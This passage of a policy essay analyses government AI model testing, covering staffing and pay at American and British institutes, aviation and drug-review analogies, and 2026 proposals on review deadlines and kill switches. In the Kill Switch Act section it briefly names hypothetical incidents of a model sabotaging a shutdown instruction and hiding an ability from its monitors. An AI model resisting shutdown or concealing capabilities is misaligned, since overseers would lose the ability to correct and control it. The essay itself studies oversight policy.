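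In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its second new name in about 16 months. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new name probably follows from that order.

The change in who runs the centre matters far more than its new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men in April to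 help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House that hears directly from the testers might act more sensibly than the Commerce Department did in June, when it shut down Anthropic's models with little testing of its own to go on. Some people also expect the centre to gain attention and money from being close to the president. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But the people who now supervise the testers also help decide what the government does about a model, and because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders cannot compare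 what the testers found with what the officials did.

Car safety works quite differently. The federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, then analyses and publishes the results, so a buyer or journalist can check how it rated a car model.

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute had new directors by November. On 30 November the directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and he read part of it to a parliamentary committee.

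### What a statute would add

The American centre's output collapsed while its legal position barely changed, which supports the abundance writers' view that capacity is mostly people. A few months of dismissals, vacancies and silence did a lot of damage to a team that had taken years to build and that companies trusted with unreleased models.

The British institute has no statute to protect it either. It is a research body inside a government department, and a minister could rename or close it. Ministers describe its role as building an evidence base to inform decisions, as in an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has grown under three prime ministers from two parties because all three wanted it. Political support can therefore protect an institute without a statute for as long as that support lasts, and a statute should be judged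 by how much it would help afterward.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan would have Congress authorise a larger centre for five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would judge the quality of its science. The centre would report to Congress every year, and the law would make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risks.

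If that had been in force in 2026, the April firing could probably have gone ahead. Congress can set qualifications for a director, but it can do little to keep one whom the president wants to remove. It could have set a deadline for naming a successor, though presidents often ignore such deadlines. Funding would still have depended on the yearly budget, because authorising a programme does not fund it.

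A statute would have made the most difference to the reports. If the law had required the centre to publish them, or to give Congress a full version and the public a redacted one, its silence would have been illegal. A committee could have demanded the missing reports, and a court might have ordered their release. Staff who objected to changes in a finding could have pointed to the law. The requirement would take up very little of the government's time, because the centre would publish after it had finished its work.

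Congress could impose the same duty on a centre close to the White House. The director could warn the president immediately and send the written findings to Congress within a month. Officials could still overrule the testers, but they would know that a committee would read both sides.

Independence from companies also requires rules. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who helped found the British institute and now chairs it, backed Anthropic early and sold his shares after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Few people would make that sacrifice voluntarily, and an institute that recruits from AI companies will keep hiring people who own smaller stakes in them. A law could require testers to sell such shares, or bar them from testing the models of companies in which they hold shares.

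Legal access to models is the hardest addition to judge. The Federation proposes that the White House study whether the centre needs a right to see models and a power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. A right of access would protect the centre if a company stopped cooperating, perhaps after a bad report. It might also make companies more guarded, so that they give testers only what the law requires instead of versions without refusals, like those OpenAI lent the British. Congress could limit that risk by letting the centre use the legal power only when a developer refuses to sign a working agreement or breaks one.

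## Hiring technical staff and buying in expertise

A legal right to see a model is of little use to a government office if nobody there can test it. Few people can do this work well, and many of them work for the companies whose models need testing. A government can try to hire them, borrow them for a year or two, or pay an outside body to test on its behalf.

### Why the jobs are hard to fill

Pay is the best-known obstacle. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, sets most salaries on a scale of fifteen grades with ten steps each. In OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), which covers the Washington area, a legal ceiling caps pay from the sixth step of the top grade, so that grade's last five steps all pay the same. My Federal Retirement, a website for federal employees, expects the scale to stay frozen in 2027. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*,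 from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, is the source of the industry figure below. It also notes that Meta has reportedly offered packages as high as $1.5 billion.

| Job | Pay a year |
|---|---|
| Federal grade 13, Washington (2026) | $121,785 to $158,322 |
| Federal grade 14, Washington (2026) | $143,913 to $187,093 |
| Federal grade 15, Washington (2026) | $169,279 to $197,200 |
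| Usual federal maximum, bonuses included (2025) | $250,600 |
| Median software engineer at an AI company | more than $500,000 |

Pahlka told the Senate in 2024 that government would probably never match these salaries. She thought this mattered less than it seemed, because companies pay the most to people who can train models, while agencies mostly need people who can use them. Her argument holds for a benefits office that wants a chatbot, but an AI institute also needs some people who can push a model to the limit of its abilities, and OpenAI would want to hire them too. The institute also needs biologists and network specialists, few of whom have offers of half a million dollars.

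Plenty of people are willing to serve. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years. In the first month, 35,000 people expressed interest.

Many applicants then face long delays in hiring. An average federal hire took 101 days in the 2024 financial year, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In 2025, OPM set a target of under 80 days. Even the Government Accountability Office, which criticises other agencies for their delays, took about 103 days to fill its most important posts, according to its Office of Inspector General. These averages cover every kind of job, but Pahlka said that technologists ready to join could easily wait nine months or longer.

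Federal agencies also select candidates poorly. For 90 per cent of openly advertised federal jobs, a personnel officer reads the résumés and the applicants rate their own skills. Pahlka described people pasting the job description into their résumés and rating themselves "master" of every skill listed. Managers often receive shortlists with no qualified candidates, and about half of all hiring attempts fail. The usual remedy is to have working specialists assess what candidates can do. Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, says that federal digital teams that hired this way spent less than half as much on recruiting as private employers.

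A chosen candidate then has to pass security vetting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits the 101 days into 55 before the candidate accepts an offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day of work. *Federal hiring reform will stall at the HR-Personnel Security handoff* (2026), a contractor's commentary published by Federal News Network, predicts that faster selection will achieve little if vetting stays slow. To work with classified threats, AI testers may also need a Top Secret clearance, which often takes more than half a year to get. Clearance normally requires American citizenship, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere.

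### Industry ties

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A researcher who joins the government from an AI company therefore usually has to sell any shares in it or avoid working on its models, and a tester who can't work on the leading developers' models has little to do. The America First Policy Institute cites this as a reason experts hesitate to join. The rule does make hiring harder, but letting testers profit when a model passes would be a much worse problem than leaving a job unfilled.

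In 2026 a candidate's past employer also became a political problem. That April the administration dropped CAISI's director, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of concern about his work for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, thanking Burns and saying the department had decided to go in another direction. Whatever the reason, his removal may discourage other researchers from leaving a laboratory for CAISI.

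The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The newspaper said some regard the arrangement as a conflict of interest, which is fair, though people can also support a policy because they believe in it.

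There is little evidence on where federal AI experts go after they leave government. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officials and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. But those officials managed their own agencies' use of AI, so a developer would gain less from hiring them than from hiring a tester who knows how the government looks for faults.

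### What the special hiring powers have delivered

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip most of the ranking rules when candidates are scarce. OPM has granted it for technical AI jobs until 2028. It shortens selection but doesn't raise salaries or speed up security clearances. Pahlka found that agencies also could not use it to hire from a shared pool, so ten agencies wanting the same kind of engineer had to run ten separate searches. The Biden White House counted more than 200 AI hires by July 2024 from a drive that combined direct hiring with fellowships.

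Many of the gains did not last. The administration shut down 18F, the government's in-house technology consultancy, in March 2025. Nearly 378,000 employees left the federal government in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). GAO notes that the hiring restrictions allowed exemptions for national security, so they did not rule out recruiting testers. By August 2026 OPM wanted technologists again, and it wanted early-career people to make up at least a third of outside hires, according to Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans* (2026). That could fill junior posts at CAISI, but it won't supply the people who lead a test of a frontier model.

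Excepted service jobs are filled outside the ordinary competition, so a manager can make an offer directly to a particular person. Senior scientific posts are a separate category with a higher pay ceiling. IFP says CAISI would need one or the other for its senior researchers and team leads, because it could not attract them on the ordinary pay scale. The extra money is modest, since the maximum salary for these posts is about $225,000.

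Bonuses can raise pay by about as much. An agency can add 25 per cent to a salary without special permission, which would take a tester at the $197,200 ceiling to $246,500. With OPM's consent the bonus can reach 50 per cent, but a limit on total pay caps most employees at about $250,000. OPM can lift that limit for posts it considers critical, and the America First Policy Institute wants it to do so for some AI jobs. But in 2024 a quarter of federal hiring managers did not know which incentives they could offer, and 26 per cent did not know which hiring shortcuts they had.

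Higher pay also needs a bigger budget. At $500,000 each, 20 salaries would use up the whole $10 million that Congress gave CAISI.

The CHIPS programme is the most encouraging American example. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion in grants for semiconductor factories and let the Commerce Department appoint a limited number of experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. The department built an office of more than 100 people, many of them from finance and the chip industry, and by January 2025 it had signed awards worth more than $30 billion. CAISI belongs to the same department, so Commerce can evidently hire quickly when it has the money and a clear job to do. But the CHIPS office recruited dealmakers, and it could offer them the unusual chance to hand out $39 billion. An institute that looks for faults in products has less to offer ambitious recruits. Not all of the staff gains lasted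 either, because the new administration laid off about a third of the office within weeks of taking over.

Agencies can avoid the pay scale by taking on staff temporarily. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, they can borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with their employer. The act doesn't cover companies, but a Pentagon exchange programme does, and the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend that programme to AI jobs across the government. The think tank also proposes a reserve of technologists who would keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. IFP regards borrowed staff as a stopgap that would not sustain even a limited CAISI. Someone who leaves after two years takes away much of what they learned there, although a steady flow of such people would keep CAISI up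 to date on how companies work.

Britain raised pay at its AI institute while keeping staff in the civil service. Job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000. The top salary combined £68,770 in basic pay with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a higher-paid government job that involves spreading the use of AI across departments but no model testing.

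At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is roughly what a senior American official earns. Yet the British institute has built a technical staff of more than 100, several times what CAISI can afford. Private salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, but the allowance is still far below what Google DeepMind can pay in the same city. The institute's other attractions are probably more important: money to hire whole teams, a great deal of computing power, early access to the best models, and ministers who support it. American pay is already near the British level, so matching it would change almost nothing.

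### Paying someone else to test

Private evaluators can pay market salaries and hire whom they like, but Stout sees a conflict of interest in verifiers paid by developers. One way around this is to stop companies from choosing their own examiners. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, handle their funding and assign them to audits.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who must join and pay for it. It can discipline its members because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency with its own examiners, backs it and can overrule it. An AI version would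 need a competent agency to do the same.

Federally funded research centres have fewer conflicts of interest. They are private, mostly non-profit organisations that work almost entirely for the government, and they don't have to follow the federal pay scale. The Federation proposes that they check the government's hacking test, with the final decision left to federal officials with security clearances. It chose the centres it names for their work on cyber security and defence, so they would be well suited to that test but less obviously suited to judging whether a model helps to culture a virus. They would also recruit from the same small pool of AI specialists.

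Companies could lend staff to the government. This would bring in the most current knowledge, but an engineer lent by Google might spend a year testing OpenAI's unreleased models and then go back to Google. Borrowed engineers could more safely build testing software or secure computers, with no access to models from their own employer or its competitors.

Pahlka's history of government technology is a warning against relying on any of these too heavily. She told the Senate that in the 1990s, leaders of both parties mistook the digital revolution for a change of tools, which government could simply buy. It therefore created elaborate rules for purchasing software and neglected to hire people who understood it. Federal procurement, she says, is now as specialised and mysterious to outsiders as the inside of an AI model. Government can clearly build deep expertise, but in her view it picked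 the wrong kinds.

The result was a cycle in which a contractor's team built a system and left, taking the knowledge with it. When the system aged or failed, the agency paid for another one, and nobody on its staff could say what had gone wrong. Pahlka accepts the use of contractors but wants a permanent internal team to decide what is needed and direct them. An institute that buys its model tests could fall into the same cycle very quickly, because each new model needs new tests.

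### The checks that Boeing did on itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a well-documented case of a regulator relying on outside experts. It has to certify every new airliner design, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees carry out some of the checks. Originally the FAA picked these engineers, and they reported to its own specialists. A newer scheme, which covered Boeing from 2009, let the company choose and manage them.

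When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA kept some of the certification work at first but later handed over more. By November 2016, Boeing's unit was responsible for 79 of the 87 certification plans.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The early design could move it by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed, where it could activate on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training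 pilots needed did not.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, the flight-control software MCAS had repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

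A House committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing had the information to see the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, including rudder cable protection.

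The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to do safety checks on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for the company to interfere with them. It also limited the FAA's power to delegate checks on critical new features before examining them itself. The FAA took over the final sign-off of each new MAX leaving the factory, and began handing part of that job back to Boeing in September 2025. In early 2024, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law found that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the employees who do the FAA's checks.

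Congress let the FAA keep delegating aircraft certification work to manufacturers because doing it all in-house looked too expensive. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

### How much has to stay inside

That argument is much weaker for frontier AI. There are about five leading American developers, and IFP's fully equipped testing centre would cost less than a twentieth of what the FAA said it needed. The United States could afford to have officials do all the important tests. The main limit is the number of people willing to do the work on a government salary, so some outside help makes sense, particularly for specialised subjects and sudden increases in work.

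Officials would still need to be able to judge that help. California tried to manage without much expertise. A 2023 state law ordered an inventory of high-risk automated systems used by state agencies. Singh recounts that the technology department polled officials with two emails and then reported that there were no such systems, but the state's unemployment programme was using an algorithm to score applicants' likelihood of fraud. As far as anyone knows, nobody lied, but an office that knew the subject would have recognised that the answer was wrong.

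The FAA had good engineers, but they were too far removed from the work to know that the design in front of them was out of date. The equivalent in AI would be if an outside laboratory certified a model in March, the company gave it new tools in May, and neither told the government. Officials therefore need to decide for themselves which dangers matter most and run the tests for those dangers within government. They also need to be told about every significant change, to talk to the outside testers without the company present, and to repeat some of the tests from scratch without warning.

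Governments have to keep more of this work in-house for AI than for aviation. The FAA had extensive standards to check Boeing's work against, but an official reading a report on a frontier model often has to decide whether the test was the right one, which takes someone who could have designed the test.

By a rough count, a testing team would need 25 to 30 people. Five experienced testers for each of the four main dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research) would make 20. Another five to ten people would have to run the computers, supervise contracts and cover for colleagues who leave. CAISI's present appropriation could just pay for such a team, but would leave no money for the outside testers it would supervise.

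## Deadlines for model review and what happens when they expire

Even a team of 25 to 30 testers would sometimes not finish a review by the day a company wanted to launch. A review deadline limits how long the agency may take, and a default rule decides whether the company may release the model if the agency misses it. In the summer of 2026, the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress all produced designs for federal oversight that differ sharply on who bears the consequences when the government is late.

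### What a deadline consists of

Suppose Congress gives an agency 30 days to review a model, and a company that wants to launch on 31 March notifies the agency on 1 March. The testers need working access, perhaps including a version that doesn't refuse requests, and a secure place to run it. If arranging that takes ten days, they have 20 left. Congress could start the 30 days only when the testers have everything they need. That would give the company a reason to provide access quickly, but it would also let the agency delay the review by asking for more documents.

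On 20 March the company sends a retrained version. If the review period continues unchanged, the agency may finish a report on a model nobody will use. If it restarts, a company that fixes a fault the testers found has to wait another month. Pausing the review period just long enough to repeat the affected tests would be fairer. It could also pause while the company leaves a question unanswered.

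If testers have not finished by the deadline, a default rule decides whether the company can release the model. If the default is release, the company loses nothing and the public bears the risk of any dangers the testers had not yet checked for. If the default is to wait, the company loses sales, its customers lose a useful tool, and the agency loses nothing by being slow. The default also affects behavior before the deadline. A company that expects automatic release benefits from answering questions slowly or submitting its model in a busy month. An agency that can hold a model back by doing nothing never has to give a reason, and the company has no decision to appeal.

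An intermediate rule could give the agency one automatic extension of fixed length, or let the company release the model to a limited group while the review continues. Congress could also set the default by how easily a company can undo a release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so a late finding is still useful, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. It would make sense to let a company release a model on its own computers if the agency misses the deadline, but make it wait to release downloadable weights. None of the main American proposals makes this distinction.

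### Thirty releases a year

Suppose the leading developers together release 30 covered models a year and each review takes 30 days. That makes 900 days of reviewing a year, or about 2.5 reviews under way on an average day. At ten evaluators per review, the agency would need about 25 evaluators to keep up.

Releases don't arrive evenly, though. If five models arrived together, the agency would need 50 evaluators. With 25, each model would get half a team, and a 30-day review would take about 60 days. Even if companies launched at random rather than in response to each other, an agency staffed for the average would be short of people about 45 per cent of the time, when three or more reviews overlapped. Five or more would overlap about a tenth of the time.

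A longer deadline can make up for some of the missing staff. Five simultaneous reviews require 1,500 evaluator-days of work. A staff of 25 supplies 750 evaluator-days in one month and 2,250 in three, so it could finish all five reviews within a 90-day limit. Companies would have to wait longer, however.

At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per specialist, 25 evaluators would cost $8.75 million a year, or about $290,000 per review, excluding computing costs. If developers paid, doubling the staff to cope with busy months would still cost them less than $600,000 per release. Lack of money is therefore a poor reason for letting models through unexamined, although finding 50 suitable people would be much harder than paying them.

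### From ninety days to thirty

President Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May 2026, and the White House had invited leading AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He rejected the draft hours before the event, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed twelve days later was nearly identical apart from the cut from 90 days to 30.

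The cut from 90 days to 30 matters a great deal to a company that releases a new model every few months, because its next model would be almost ready after a 90-day wait. A 30-day review can overlap with the company's own final tests, and David Sacks, who had opposed the draft, argued that developers could now take part without delaying a launch. But testers lose the extra time that would have helped them through a busy month.

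The order also leaves most of the deadline undefined. The 30 days are counted back from the date the company chooses for sharing the model with trusted partners. The White House set no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, and the order has no rules for pausing the clock or for what happens if testers need more than 30 days. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company can legally release its model even if the review is unfinished. But after Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month, a company has good reason to wait until officials are satisfied, which brings the disadvantages of a licensing system without a date by which the wait must end.

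### OpenAI's deadline and Anthropic's violations

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on the day Trump signed the order. It wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the centre is able to do the work, to require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Institute for Security and Technology judged this evaluation gate to be only as strong as the agency behind it. Testers would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. They would recommend improvements but could not approve or block a release. The company would decide whether to launch, then publish the findings and its response.

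The law would set a deadline, but OpenAI doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the company could release the model without penalty. The law would also specify how much a model has to change before it needs a new evaluation. Without a threshold, a company that updates its model every month could be under review all year. The threshold would also largely determine CAISI's workload.

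The Institute for Security and Technology also objects that this default reverses the usual precaution, because a model is released when the regulator is too busy to review it. It proposes that Congress either match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension. The institute does see a legitimate reason for the design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But the remaining safeguards are publicity before a release and liability after it, and neither can undo a catastrophe.

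The criticism of the default is fair, but a bigger weakness in the plan is that CAISI couldn't stop a model even if it finished its review on time. When it misses a deadline, the public loses only a warning. An extension would help only if somebody could act on what the testers found in the extra weeks.

Anthropic answered eight days later with a plan that does include such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The detailed proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more cautious than that and offers lawmakers a range of options. Developers would test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could step in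 if it found one of four violations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do a proper job.
- The evaluation or the company's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further model releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

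This plan has no review deadline. Instead, it makes it illegal for a company to rush its evaluator, which is a clever way to deal with a developer who controls both the launch date and the evaluator's access. The rule is vague, though, because nobody could be sure in advance whether ten days was enough. A slow agency would also leave the public exposed, even though the headline was about blocking, because the agency would work from reports that companies and evaluators had already produced, and no launch would have to wait for it. Lawmakers who wanted launches to wait would have to add a waiting period.

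Some of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would narrow the power further. One would let the agency get remedies only from a court, except for temporary emergency measures, which would end after a set time unless the court upheld them. Another would let the agency act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also leave the government unable to act if its testers found a danger that the hired evaluator had missed. That could easily happen with testers as good as the British institute's.

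Both companies have commercial interests in these designs. Automatic release benefits a developer that launches models often, as does replacing state rules with a single federal law, which OpenAI requests in the same blueprint. According to Axios, Anthropic could expect to be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Its plan would cover only companies that use a great deal of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Most challengers would be exempt until they became serious rivals, when all the duties would apply at once. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, saying its audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up reaching the frontier.

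The summary Anthropic published alongside its plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, allows that governments could start with a lighter approach and tighten it as models improve. That is reasonable advice, but it would also be convenient for a company facing regulation.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. It would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That is much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology reads the draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten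 times its current appropriation.

A discussion draft is only a text for comment, but on 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a bill developed from it, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no waiting period before a release, but a developer has to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it launches. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier reports at least every six months and covers models the company uses only internally, which a review tied to launches would miss. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce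 Secretary, who can issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use.

The strictest deadlines in the bill apply to the Secretary. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement, lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show that the evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. If officials do nothing after the first order, the restriction ends, and they can't issue another on the same facts. Ending the restriction by default seems right when the government can shut down a company's main product.

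The bill is harsher on companies in that no court may review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issues a final one. For up to 45 days, a company can otherwise appeal only to the department that gave the order. The old film censorship cases required much quicker review by a judge.

Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls for that purpose. Commerce might have argued that it was acting on a different ground, concern about foreign spies, and a court would have had to decide.

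The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government respond to incidents instead of delaying models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Examples include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding an ability from its monitors, or doing something unintended that kills ten people.

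A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of the order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The order has no expiry date, though the company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This default against the company is easy to defend just after its model has resisted a shutdown. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, already badly short of staff, would handle these petitions and would find it easiest to leave them unanswered.

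| Proposal | What the time limit applies to | Length | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Early access to a model | Up to 30 days | Not stated; release is legal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's evaluation | Left to Congress | Company may release |
| Anthropic's framework | No fixed limit | Enough time for the evaluator | Model can stay on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency restriction | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Restriction ends |
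| AI Kill Switch Act | Reply to a company's petition | 5 days | Restriction stays |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes closest to making companies wait by default. It would require a company to take part in government testing before putting an advanced model on the market. Republican Josh Hawley sponsored the bill, with one co-sponsor from each party. Biometric Update covered the proposal in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as referred to the Commerce Committee that September.

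None of these bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and was still there in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by the middle of that month (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. The Center for American Progress called the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills early attempts, and their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

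### What drug review shows about defaults and deadlines

Under a 1938 American statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer on the case, judged the safety evidence incomplete, which kept the application from taking effect. Each time the company sent more evidence, she found it inadequate and the 60 days began again. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey kept it off the American market because the law let her restart the 60 days and because she was stubborn. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a company now has to wait for the FDA to approve its drug.

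The new default protected patients when the agency was busy but gave it little reason to be quick. By the late 1980s companies and patient groups, especially people with AIDS, were protesting the delays. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and aim to finish most reviews within a set time. The goals are now usually ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that promises a major advance, though an important late addition to the file can extend them. The fee for a full application is more than $4 million. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

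If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug stays off the market. The deadline still puts pressure on officials, because they report their performance to Congress, which has to renew the fees drug companies pay the agency every five years.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of that pressure in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and about 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the 5.5 figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to almost 28.

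FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant difference. The researchers corrected their data but stood by the conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were not the easy cases, and this weakens the possible explanation that difficult cases pile up at the end because they take longest. The size of the effect is in doubt, but the evidence that deadlines can make reviews worse is good enough to take seriously.

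Deadline pressure would probably weaken an AI review more than a drug review if models were released by default when time ran out. An FDA official who runs out of time can refuse approval and ask for more evidence, and the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's plan, a model would be released even if testers hadn't finished, so they would be tempted to skip the slow tests and write up the quick ones.

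Fees would suit AI review, since a frontier developer could easily pay $290,000. But an agency funded by fees depends on the companies that pay them, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the drug industry before each renewal of its fee program. Congress could reduce that dependence by setting the fee in law and keeping review times out of the negotiations.

### A short wait that officials can extend

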